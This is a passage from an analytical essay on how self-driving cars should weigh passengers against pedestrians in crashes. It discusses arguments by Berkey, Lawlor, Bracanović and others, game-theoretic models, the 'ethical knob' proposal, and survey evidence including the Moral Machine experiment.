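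A critic can add that occupant-favouring cars might make everyone safer than they are now, even if they help the rich most, and that people may refuse to buy any other kind of autonomous car. Berkey agrees that occupant-favouring cars would be better than no autonomous cars. But he doubts that these are the only options, because firms could explain to buyers that an impartial car is already much safer than driving themselves. He may be too hopeful about advertising, but firms can't claim that nobody wants an impartial car if they haven't tried to sell one.

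He concludes from this that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, and that a firm that breaks this duty commits "a very serious moral violation". Once one firm has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because most buyers will choose the occupant-favouring cars anyway and a firm that holds back would lose business without making anybody safer. He takes no position on whether individual customers may buy these cars, but thinks the law would ideally forbid firms to sell them.

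It is hard to deny the first firm the excuse that Berkey gives its followers. If a firm has good reason to think that a rival will launch a car that favours its passengers next month, its own restraint will also make little difference, and each firm can say the same about the others. Followers may also do harm. If even a tenth of a follower's customers would have accepted an impartial car, selling them a partial one puts more pedestrians at risk. There may also be no identifiable first firm, since cars can come to favour passengers without anyone deciding that they should. These difficulties make Berkey's preference for a legal rule more convincing than his division of duties among firms.

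### Staying in lane

Lawlor reaches a different result by asking where people are supposed to be. He bases his argument against swerving on safe spaces, which include pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands. Cars don't have to make these places as safe as possible, but they may not drive into them to reduce the number of casualties. In his example Freak Wind, a gust blows two pedestrians into the road while a third manages to stay on the pavement. Lawlor thinks the car should brake in its lane rather than swerve into the third, even though the other two are blameless. Lawlor would presumably disagree with Kauppinen about Lost Runners if Ned is on a pavement.

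This approach avoids having to judge who was careless. In another case, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light in front of a car, which can hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist in the cycle lane. The motorcyclist is at fault but her passenger isn't, so asking who deserves protection gives a mixed answer. Lawlor says it was the motorcyclist's job to keep her passenger safe, and the car's job is to stay out of the cycle lane.

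Lawlor counts the inside of the car as a safe space too. A passenger in a self-driving car that obeys the law is doing nothing wrong and has a right to be there. In Mountain Side, five pedestrians run across a mountain road in front of a car. The car can brake in its lane and kill the five, swerve onto the pavement and kill a sixth pedestrian, or drive off the cliff and kill its passenger. Lawlor thinks it should brake and stay in its lane.

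The same rule that seems so far to favour passengers can also put them in much greater danger. In Truck, a lorry appears in front of a car carrying five people. If the car stays in lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each passenger has a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 1 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian on the pavement. Lawlor says that it should not swerve, because 1 per cent is far from negligible. The table gives expected deaths and compares his rule with an impartial car and one with *w* = 2.

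| Case | Stay in lane | Swerve | Impartial | *w* = 2 | Lawlor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 0.45 (pedestrian) | 0.30 (passenger) | Barrier | Straight on | Straight on |
| Mountain Side | 5 (pedestrians) | 1 (passenger or pedestrian on pavement) | Either swerve | Onto pavement | Straight on |
| Truck | 1.80 (passengers) | 0.01 (pedestrian) | Swerve | Swerve | Straight on |

In a thousand crashes like Truck, staying in lane would kill about 1,800 passengers and swerving would kill about 10 pedestrians. Lawlor defends staying in lane with a medical comparison. A surgeon may not save five patients by performing a procedure that has a 1 per cent chance of killing a healthy young man who hasn't consented. Lawlor also argues that his rule lets careful people control their own safety, because a pedestrian who stays on the pavement needn't fear that somebody else's recklessness will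 send a car into her. Both points have some force, but 180 expected deaths for each one avoided is a lot to accept for the sake of predictability.

When the car is already heading for someone and could avoid them only by endangering its passengers, Lawlor's rule protects the passengers, however many people are in the road. When the danger ahead is to the passengers, and the car could save them only by turning towards someone else, the passengers must bear it. The rule gives no weight to family in either situation. Whether it favours passengers overall depends on how often each situation arises. It probably does in towns, where people step into the road more often than lorries appear in the wrong lane.

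Lawlor and Kauppinen disagree most directly about the passenger's innocence. Lawlor thinks being lawfully in the car is enough for a passenger to keep her protection, while Kauppinen thinks choosing a lawful but dangerous activity is enough to weaken it. Jerry's case is awkward for Lawlor because "staying in lane" means following the road, and Jerry's car has already left it. Janey's patch of grass is surely as safe a space as a pavement, and on Lawlor's view so is Jerry's seat, so the ban on swerving doesn't settle which of them to protect. Kauppinen can at least say that only Jerry set out in a car.

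## Models of what happens when everyone's car favours its passengers

If the law let people choose how their own car treats its passengers, most would probably choose to give passengers priority. Gogoll and Müller argue in *Autonomous cars* that everyone would then be in more danger than if the state imposed one harm-minimising setting on every car. If they are right, people have a selfish reason to support a mandatory setting.

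Their worked example has two cars and three people, each equally likely to be in either car. Suppose one car carries two people, the other carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. If both cars protect their own occupants, each group is equally likely to die, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5. If both cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. Before anyone knows who sits where, each person's chance of dying is 1/2 if the cars protect their own occupants and 1/3 if they minimise harm.

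The example includes no pedestrians. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović quotes Gogoll and Müller's rule as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!", but Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people" includes pedestrians. This matters because pedestrians have no car whose settings they can choose.

### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. The standard case has this structure when two people take turns as passenger and pedestrian. In one conflict, Ada is the passenger in her own car and Ben is on foot in front of it. In the other, Ben is the passenger in his own car and Ada is on foot. The table shows the sum of each person's two risks of death, with Ada's total first.

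| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car favours its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's car minimises harm | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.75, 0 |
| Ada's car favours its passenger | 0, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.45 |

If both cars minimise harm, each person hits the barrier once and is safe on foot. If only Ada's car favours its passenger, she is safe both times, while Ben faces 0.30 in his own car and 0.45 in front of hers. (His 0.75 is a sum of risks. His chance of dying in at least one of two independent crashes would be 0.615, which leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged.)

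Whatever Ben does, Ada lowers her own total by 0.30 if she chooses passenger priority. The same is true for Ben, so they end up at 0.45 each when they could have had 0.30 each. A promise between them would not help much, since nobody can see how a car is set until it crashes. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with cheats, but a pedestrian seldom meets the same car in more than one emergency. Gogoll and Müller argue that even people willing to sacrifice themselves to save a greater number eventually notice that others are taking advantage of them and switch to passenger priority. Carmakers could agree on a common standard without the state, but agreement is difficult in a global industry, especially on a setting that customers don't want.

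The loss comes entirely from the gap between the two risks. If the barrier and the road each carried a 0.30 chance of death, Ada and Ben would face 0.30 each whether both cars took the barrier or both drove on. Each would still gain by being the only one with passenger priority, but they would lose nothing by both having it. A mild preference also causes no loss, because two cars with *w* = 1.2 would still take the barrier in the standard case. The harm done by universal passenger priority therefore depends on how often the pedestrian's risk exceeds the passenger's by a factor of less than *w*.

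Unequal risks are probably common, since a car body protects its occupants and a pedestrian has no such protection. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses 2,000 simulated scenarios to compare a selfish planner with one designed to distribute risk fairly. The fair planner shifted risk from pedestrians and other vulnerable road users to the car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. The dilemma depends on this kind of inequality, although the size of the benefit depends on how the simulation estimates harm.

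Family priority produces the same payoff table if the players are two families instead of two individuals. It also makes the selfish choice more tempting, because the owner does not have to fear that her car will hit her own child.

### People who mostly ride and people who mostly walk

Ada and Ben are passengers exactly as often as they are pedestrians, but few people are. Let *s* be the chance that a person in a conflict like the standard case is the passenger. If all cars minimise harm, that person's risk of death per conflict is 0.30*s*. If all cars favour their passengers, it is 0.45(1 − *s*).

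| *s* | All cars minimise harm | All cars favour passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always on foot) | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.338 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 (always in the car) | 0.30 | 0 |

Universal passenger priority is safer for a person only when *s*, the share of conflicts in which they are the passenger, exceeds 0.6. More generally, *s* must exceed *p*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* is the pedestrian's risk if the car stays on the road and *q* is the passenger's risk if it hits the barrier. If *p* is 0.90 and *q* is 0.10, only someone who is the passenger in more than nine out of ten conflicts would be safer.

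People who mostly ride and people who mostly walk disagree even ex ante about whether cars should favour their passengers. A man with *s* = 0.8 faces no prisoner's dilemma, because he is safest when his own car favours him and he also prefers every car favouring its passengers to none doing so. A woman who never rides isn't a player in the game, because she has no setting to choose and cannot reward or punish anyone else's choice. Harsanyi's test avoids this disagreement only by stipulating that *s* is 0.5, and Francis and Karhu's appeal to everyone's ex ante interests has the same limitation.

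A vote would not necessarily solve the problem. Each conflict has one passenger and one pedestrian, so *s*, a person's chance of being the passenger, averages 0.5 over everyone involved, but it can differ between people. In a hypothetical town, everyone is equally likely to be caught in a conflict, but 80 per cent of people have *s* = 0.625 and the other 20 per cent are always on foot. Universal passenger priority would lower the majority's risk of death per conflict from 0.188 to 0.169 and raise the minority's from 0 to 0.45. If people voted for their own safety, passenger priority would win by four to one, and expected deaths per conflict would rise from 0.30 to 0.45.

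People can also easily overestimate their own *s*, which is a share of conflicts, not journeys. Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, points out that a pedestrian takes longer than a passenger to cover the same distance and meets more traffic on the way. Someone who makes half her journeys on foot may therefore have an *s* well below 0.5.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, also assume equal exposure when they criticise Derek Leben's proposal that cars should protect whoever stands to lose most. In their example, a car can drive on, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's rule makes it swerve. They object that someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 0.45 chance of dying if the car swerves and 0.225 if it drives on. But a person who was the lone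 pedestrian in more than 40 per cent of such crashes would be safer under Leben's rule.

### An adjustable knob

The "ethical knob" that Contissa and his colleagues propose has three basic positions. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, an egoistic car always protects its passengers, and an impartial car gives every life equal weight. When the passengers are in no danger and the car can hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

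They also suggest extending the egoistic mode to the passenger's family or "significant others". The passenger sets the knob, and a stranger who hires the car has no reason to set it to protect the owner's child. An owner who wanted that protection would have to lock the knob before letting anyone else ride.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. At position *x*, the passenger's life has weight *x* and a third party's has weight 1 − *x*, so the passenger weight *w* is *x*/(1 − *x*). A setting of 0.5 is impartial. At 0.6, *w* is 1.5, which is the tipping point in the standard case because both weighted harms are 0.18. At 0.95, *w* is 19.

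In the paper's example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing someone else. With the knob at 0.6, the car multiplies the passenger's risk by 0.6 and the other person's by 0.4. The results are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk is 0.7 instead, their weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

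The number 0.6 appears both here and in the exposure calculation because both use the same test. A person's risk is lowest if every car takes the barrier when *sq* is less than (1 − *s*)*p*, and a knob at position *x* applies that test with *x* in place of *s*. If *s* is the same for every type of crash, a universal setting therefore protects a person best when it equals that person's own *s*. Someone with *s* = 0.8 would want every car to have *w* = 4, and someone who never rides would want every knob at 0. If people set only their own car, however, the safest position for each of them is 1. The difference between 1 and *s* measures how far a person's safest choice for their own car is from the setting they would want for every car, and the two differ even for someone who rides in cars a lot.

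The proposal also has a legal purpose. A human driver who stays on course to save her own life may be able to plead a state of necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a present danger. She must not have voluntarily caused the danger or had another way to avoid it, and the harm must be proportionate to it. A programmer is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers her. Contissa and his colleagues hope that a knob restores the defence by returning the choice to someone whose life is at stake. The user could then escape criminal liability but might still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

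With the knob at 0.95, a car facing a 10 per cent risk to its passenger would drive on even if that was certain to kill a pedestrian. They doubt that this would be lawful, and they would hold both the manufacturer and the user liable if the knob permitted an illegal choice. A cap on *x* would be the obvious remedy.

Necessity raises a further difficulty. Contissa and his colleagues deny the user the excuse that the car merely continued on its course, because she sets the knob in advance. Yet they still allow her the excuse of necessity, which also seems to depend on responding to a danger that is already present. Someone who sets the knob in her driveway is not in an emergency, and she has several ways of avoiding one.

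### Costs that change the choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only their own risk of death. If Ada also cares about Ben, she may not be tempted by passenger priority. It lowers her risk by 0.30 and raises his by 0.45, so she has no reason to choose it if she values his life at least two-thirds as much as her own.

Insurance could discourage passenger priority even among people who don't care about pedestrians at all. Suppose that one trip in ten million involves a dilemma crash (an invented rate), and that Ada would pay £5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Passenger priority reduces her risk by three in a hundred million per trip, which is worth 15 pence to her, but adds 4.5 in a hundred million to pedestrians' risk. If her insurer prices that added risk at the same rate, the surcharge is 22.5 pence, and she will turn the knob back from the egoistic setting.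 A richer person who would pay more than £7.50 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death would keep that setting and pay the surcharge. The surcharge could therefore deter most people and leave passenger priority as a luxury.

In lecture slides, Contissa and colleagues report preliminary results from a simulation in which selfish settings carry a penalty. It treats road safety as a public good, something everyone benefits from but each person is tempted to let others provide. A thousand simulated cars start with random knob positions and go through a thousand rounds of a thousand accidents each, adjusting their knobs from experience. When the penalty is low, the population quickly becomes egoistic. When it is moderate, the population settles more slowly, and when it is high, the population becomes altruistic. The penalty stands for anything from a premium or a fine to a bad conscience,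 so we can't use the simulation to predict the outcome until someone establishes what the real penalties would be.

In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulate a car that learns its own knob setting from experience of collisions, instead of letting the passenger choose it. They use a genetic algorithm (a search that keeps and varies the best candidates) to improve a population of neural networks. They aim for a compromise between the passenger's preferences and social values, but the designers still have to decide how much weight to give each.

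Conscience can change the structure of the game as well as its stakes. Suppose Ada's guilt about exploiting Ben would outweigh the 0.30 she saves if his car were impartial, but she would feel no guilt if his car favoured him. She would then want to match his setting. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which people gladly cooperate if they are confident that others will. A mandatory setting would still help by providing that confidence, but a public register of settings might too.

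Which game people are playing is partly an empirical question. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates payoffs from recorded lane changes on roads shared by automated and human-driven vehicles. Only about 4 per cent of the situations were social dilemmas for the vehicle changing lane, and 11 per cent for the vehicle that had to respond. Most of those were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas. The recordings contained only successful lane changes, so they left out drivers who refused to give way. Making room for a merging car is also far less risky than accepting a 0.30 chance of death. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every conflict in traffic is a prisoner's dilemma.

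### No setting, a personal setting or a mandatory one

Bracanović objects to both personal and mandatory settings. He would give cars no rule for choosing one person's life over another's.

He argues against personal settings on the grounds that most passengers would choose selfishly and more people would die as a result. He adds that an egoistic car uses other people merely as means, and gives the example of a car that runs over a delivery driver to stop itself crashing into the back of a truck. This objection fits that example, but in the standard case the car doesn't use anyone as a means.

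Bracanović objects that a mandatory setting takes a life-and-death decision away from individuals and gives it to the state. That is true for the passenger, but the pedestrian has no say under personal settings either. He also argues that even utilitarians should worry about the rule's side effects. They generally condemn killing one patient for organs, as the surgeon does in Foot's example, because people would become afraid of hospitals. Under a mandatory setting, he says, a person would similarly die just because she crossed a particular street at a particular time, and the public would live in fear of this.

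But a pedestrian killed by a car that brakes in its lane has also crossed the wrong street at the wrong time. Bracanović considers the objection that fewer deaths might mean less fear, and replies that people may care less about statistics than about controlling their own fate or protecting their families. He says he is drawing a conceptual comparison, not predicting how people would feel. Without such a prediction, though, a utilitarian has no reason to think the fear would outweigh the lives saved.

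He argues for having no ethics setting. He accepts that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but thinks that having no setting would save the second most and avoid the moral damage. In an illustration from 2024, he imagines that self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 100 to 50 and that ethics settings would save another 25 lives. Refusing the settings would then mean 25 more deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for keeping the state out of the decision.

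The second-place ranking is also uncertain. If a car without a setting simply brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian in the standard case, just as a car with *w* = 2 would. In Lawlor's Truck case, staying in lane would kill far more people on average than a selfish car's swerve would. Personal settings do worse than no setting when they make a car leave its course and hit a larger number of people. Which policy kills more depends on the mix of crashes, and Bracanović gives no figures for that mix.

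Bracanović later argued that a mandatory setting that only counts lives is also unjust, because it treats passengers and pedestrians as equals. Passengers benefit more from self-driving cars, are less exposed to danger and, having handed over the driving, bear no responsibility for what the car does. He imagines a car taking four people home from a party that must either hit three construction workers or sacrifice its passengers. A car that only counts lives would hit the workers, because there are fewer of them. Programming cars to take account of personal details such as age or dependants would avoid some such results, but Bracanović thinks this would be discrimination, so he rejects the mandatory setting altogether.

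If passengers as a group owe something to pedestrians as a group, a simpler remedy is for the law to set *w* below 1 for every car. If everyone faces the same risk, any *w* below 0.75 would spare the three workers, and the car would not need to know who anyone was. The objection is therefore much stronger against setting *w* at exactly 1 than against having a mandatory rule.

Counting lives also gives people a reason to travel with others, since an impartial car drives on in the standard case if it has a second passenger. Gogoll and Müller consider whether a mandatory rule would encourage people to share cars, or even to pay somebody to ride with them for protection, though they think paying is highly unlikely.

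### If impartial cars go unsold

The most practical objection to a mandatory impartial setting is that people may not buy the cars. Contissa and his colleagues warn that many might refuse to use them and so miss out on a large improvement in safety. Surveys give this worry some support, since people in them approve of impartial cars but would rather ride in ones that protect their passengers. The adoption argument, which is the rule consequentialist case for passenger priority, is based on this worry.

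Simple arithmetic can support this argument, as long as favouring passengers adds few deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-driven cars kill 10 people per billion kilometres, impartial self-driving cars kill 2, and self-driving cars with passenger priority kill 2.5. If impartial cars covered 40 per cent of the distance driven, the overall rate would be 6.8. Cars with passenger priority would lower the rate further if they covered 43 per cent, and at 60 per cent it would be 5.5. But if favouring passengers raised their own rate to 6, they would have to cover more than 80 per cent.

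The argument succeeds only if buyers actually refuse impartial cars, and don't just tell a researcher that they would. They must keep refusing after the cars have been in use for some years, and they must drive themselves instead of taking a train. There must also be no better way to change their minds, such as cheaper insurance or lower taxes on the safer cars. Berkey replies that firms could explain to buyers that even an impartial car is much safer for them than driving themselves.

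The people in Gogoll and Müller's model care only about their own risk, so if passenger priority were unavailable, they would buy the impartial car as long as it was safer for them than driving. The adoption argument for passenger priority works only if some buyers turn down a safer car because they dread being sacrificed by it or can't bear to put a child in it. Such people certainly exist, but it is inconsistent to argue for a mandatory setting by assuming that buyers care only about their own risk, and then argue against it by assuming that the same buyers act on these feelings. The rarer dilemma crashes are, the more the adoption argument relies on these feelings.

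Pedestrians might still accept cars that favour passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whom Bracanović quotes, imagine two companies whose cars both eliminate 80 per cent of deaths. The first company's cars divide the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, and the second's divide them nine to one in favour of passengers. Out of 100 original deaths, 20 remain, and pedestrians account for 10 of them with the first company and 18 with the second. If pedestrians had been half of the original victims, even the biased cars would cut their deaths from 50 to 18. Pedestrians would then have a good reason to prefer the biased cars to no self-driving cars, and an equally good reason to prefer the first company's cars to both. Once most people had given up driving, there would be few reluctant drivers left to win over, so passenger priority would have lost its justification,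 but by then nearly every owner would be used to it.

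## Surveys and experiments on whom people want cars to protect

The claim that buyers would refuse impartial cars rests heavily on six online surveys from 2015, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015). The researchers recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and gave them 25 cents each. Most participants thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They liked the idea of other people owning such cars, but preferred that their own car protect its passengers.

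Science published the final version in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces it with notes for students. The revised preprint has the same sample sizes and medians but slightly bolder wording. In the preprint, people are "vastly" less likely to buy a car under regulation, where the journal has "much".

### What people call moral

In the first study, 182 participants considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Seventy-six per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger (95 per cent confidence interval 69 to 82). They then rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0, for protecting the passenger at all costs, to 100, for minimising casualties. The median answer was 85. When they guessed how cars would actually be programmed, the median was 70, so if anything they expected cars to protect passengers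 more than they thought moral.

These answers are weaker evidence for impartiality than they seem. When every death is certain, someone who thinks a passenger should count five times as much as a pedestrian would still sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, just as an impartial person would.

The second study, with 451 participants, is more informative because it varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was strong at five or more.

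Partiality towards passengers is only one possible explanation for that low figure. The car had to leave its course to spare the pedestrian, and an impartial person has no reason to prefer one certain death to another. In the fourth study, participants also gave low marks to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, although no passenger was in danger. People seem to dislike a car turning towards anyone when this saves no lives overall, and that alone could account for much of the resistance in the one-for-one case.

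The typical moral judgement in these two studies is therefore consistent with any passenger weight *w* between 1 and about 5. The answer in the standard case depends on whether *w* is above 1.5, so two people who gave identical answers throughout could disagree about the standard case.

### What people would buy

The fourth study gives the clearest evidence that people are less willing to buy a self-sacrificing car than to approve of one. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among types of algorithm, first by how moral each one was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase.

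This result is convincing because an algorithm that swerved into a pedestrian to save ten others scored well on all three questions. So the participants had no general objection to owning a car that would kill one person to save ten. They became reluctant when that person would be inside the car they had imagined buying.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma between Ada and Ben, except that these participants thought the self-sacrificing car was better and still gave it a lower rating as a car to buy.

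This needn't be hypocrisy, since someone can think it admirable to give a kidney to a stranger without intending to give one. A participant who rated the sacrifice as highly moral in that sense may also have thought, as Scheffler does, that people are permitted to decline it. The question about morality didn't separate what a car must do from what it would be noble for its owner to accept. That distinction matters a good deal for a defender of impartial cars, because only a judgement that the car must make the sacrifice would show that participants thought passenger priority wrong.

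### What people would have the law require

In the fifth study, 376 participants considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice about equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support for enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every version. Support was highest for an algorithm that saved ten people, with a confidence interval for the average of 33 to 46 out of 100.

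The difference between drivers and algorithms fits Kauppinen's excuse for Sherry, which applies only to someone at the wheel. But a law about software still lacked majority support, so the horror of turning the wheel oneself can't be the whole reason people resist such a law.

In the sixth study, 393 people answered questions about buying cars under regulation. The median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 if the government did not regulate the algorithm and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties. In the most favourable scenario, participants imagined riding alone and dying to save ten pedestrians, yet average support for government enforcement of this sacrifice was still only between 36 and 48. Bonnefon and colleagues based the adoption argument on these answers.

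The gap between 59 and 21 is large, but both numbers are ratings, so a median of 21 does not mean that 21 per cent of people would buy the car. The adoption argument depends on a forecast of kilometres driven, which cannot be derived from this gap.

The setting of the question may also have widened the gap, because participants had just pictured their own deaths in a crash when they were asked about buying the car that would kill them. Buyers in a showroom may be thinking about price and boot space instead. But one widely reported death might make buyers think about sacrifice too, since Bonnefon and colleagues expect such crashes to influence the public more than their rarity warrants. They describe their figures as a record of opinion at the very beginning of a new issue, and say that opinion might not last.

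The results of Krügel's German survey are more encouraging, and its sample, unlike the Mechanical Turk samples, was representative. The two sets of results are compatible because accepting a somewhat higher risk to benefit other road users is much easier than accepting certain death.

### A relative in the car

In the third study, 259 participants imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a family member was in the car than when they were alone, but the average rating with a family member was still above the midpoint of the scale, with a confidence interval of 54 to 66.

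On a scale from 1 to 100, participants' median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. With two people on board and ten in the road, protecting the passengers requires giving each of them more than 5 times the weight of a pedestrian. The participants' moral judgements implied a lower weight on average, but they leaned towards buying a car that used a higher one.

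The study can't establish that people want cars to favour their families, because it compares riding with a family member to riding alone. Adding a relative changes several things at once. For example, a second person in the car would die, which gives even an impartial person a little more reason to protect the car. Comparing a family member with a co-worker would remove this difference.

The sixth study put the participant's own child in the car. According to Science in the Classroom's notes, participants thought it more moral to sacrifice a lone passenger than passengers who included a relative. But many people would want to protect any child, so a parent who refuses to let the car sacrifice her son may be responding to his age, his place in the car or her relationship with him.

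The more serious problem is that the relative was always a passenger, so protecting passengers and protecting family meant the same thing. A parent who asks for a car that always puts its passengers first may not realise that it would hit her own child in the road if that were necessary to protect them. These surveys can't show whether she wanted the car to favour its passengers or her family.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish passenger priority from family priority. Participants would choose which of two children of the same age to protect, one in the car and one in the road. Their own child would be in the car in one version and in the road in the other. People who want passenger priority would protect the child in the car both times, and people who want family priority would protect their own child both times. An impartial person would have no reason to change her answer when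 the children swapped places.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of the subject did not include relatives. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million visitors to a game-like website. Visitors saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, one showing who would die if it stayed on course and the other showing who would die if it swerved. They chose the outcome they preferred, usually in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The researchers, who included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, said they left out spouses and relatives because their earlier work had found no strong effect on moral preferences. This matches the moral ratings in the third study, but not what people said they would buy.

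The website varied nine things, including the species, number, age, sex and social status of the potential victims. Each dilemma could also set passengers against pedestrians, or one group of pedestrians against another. To separate the effects, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each attribute. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with the attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaged over the dilemmas' other features.

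For age, the difference was 0.49. Visitors had to save one side or the other, so when young characters faced elderly ones, the young survived about 74.5 per cent of the time and the elderly about 25.5 per cent. The difference in favour of letting the car continue on its course was only 0.06, or about 53 per cent of choices against 47 per cent.

To compare preferences for saving passengers and pedestrians, Awad and colleagues used only dilemmas that set the two groups against each other with no crossing signals. Signals applied only to pedestrians, and visitors were less inclined to save those who crossed illegally. If the researchers had pooled all the dilemmas, some of the disapproval of jaywalking would have looked like a preference for passengers. They also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, so that a reluctance to swerve would not be mistaken for a preference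 about passengers.

Participants had a weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers. Of the nine preferences measured, only the one for staying on course was weaker. The three strongest were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly.

This differs greatly from the 23 per cent approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found for sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. Part of the explanation is probably that their car had to swerve to save the pedestrian, whereas the Moral Machine's car was as likely to start out heading for the barrier as for the pedestrians. But Moral Machine participants' preference for staying on course was too small to explain the whole difference. The questions also differed. Asking whether a car should sacrifice its passenger for one other person suggests that the other person's death is the default and that the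 sacrifice needs a reason, while a forced choice between two pictures has no such default.

### How small is the effect?

The passenger effect is small partly because of the design of the dilemmas. In nearly all of them, the two groups differed in something besides their location. For example, if two people are in the car and two dogs are on the crossing, or the other way round, almost everyone saves the people. These answers don't measure any preference for or against passengers, but they count towards the average.

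As a made-up example, suppose one dilemma in six sets pets against people and everybody saves the people. If visitors' preference for pedestrians was 0.12 in the remaining dilemmas, it would be 0.10 overall. Strong preferences about age and number would dilute it further. Awad and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point in their supplementary material. They expected that including dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, would increase the passenger effect and halve the effects of age, sex, species, fitness and status. They had recently added a few such dilemmas to the website but left them out of the main results.

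The same average can also come from mild preferences or from strong disagreement. If 55 per cent of visitors always saved pedestrians and the other 45 per cent always saved passengers, the effect would be 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if every visitor were nearly indifferent and saved pedestrians in 55 dilemmas out of a hundred. A government could impose a single rule on the indifferent population without much trouble, but nearly half of the divided population would think the rule wrong.

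For the same reason, the effect can't be converted into a value of *w*. A person with *w* = 1.01 and a person with *w* = 4 would both save one passenger over one pedestrian every time, and the Moral Machine would record the same answer for both. Varying the number of people on each side would help distinguish them, but the published effect averages over those numbers.

The passenger effect is also the least reliable of the nine. Most visitors were university-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and all had chosen to visit the site. The researchers reweighted their American respondents to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. The other effects kept their direction and order, but the passenger effect changed rank. Reweighting doesn't fully correct for self-selection, because it assumes that people who visited the site think like demographically similar people who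 didn't.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their patterns of preference into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters' preferences on age and status differed a good deal. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the preference for people who cross legally seemed equally strong in all three.

Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reported that Japan ranked first for saving pedestrians over passengers. The South China Morning Post reported that people in China were more likely than people in Western countries to save the passengers. Both reports are consistent with the finding about clusters, because a cluster's average can hide large differences among its members, but they make it risky to talk about an "Eastern" attitude to passengers.

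Rankings can also make small differences look large. If the preference for pedestrians ranged from 0.02 in one country to 0.20 in another (invented figures), the country in last place would still save pedestrians 51 times in a hundred. Rescaled scores need the same caution. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, a 2026 paper, compares language models' choices with Moral Machine results on number, age and status. It scores the country with the weakest preference 0 and the country with the strongest 1, so a country with a score near 0 may still share the general preference but hold it less strongly.

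Some of the national samples were also small. The researchers included any country with at least 100 respondents, and the samples ranged from 101 to 448,125. Only some of each visitor's dilemmas counted towards the passenger comparison. The website's country ranking is too weak a basis for a carmaker to change its software from one country to another.

### Judging as a passenger or as a pedestrian

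Visitors to the Moral Machine judged crashes as outside observers, but people answer differently when they imagine themselves in the crash. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants judged what a car should do from either the passenger's or the pedestrian's point of view. Those in the pedestrian's position were more inclined to sacrifice the passenger. This difference appeared in two experiments and persisted even when a single passenger faced the largest groups of pedestrians.

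Most participants nonetheless thought the car should sacrifice its one passenger to save two or more pedestrians, even when they had taken the passenger's point of view. Two pedestrians is a stricter test than the ten in Bonnefon and colleagues' first study. If every death is certain, sacrificing one passenger for two pedestrians implies a weight *w* of 2 or less. The majority's moral judgement is therefore inconsistent with a weight around 5, but it doesn't settle the standard case.

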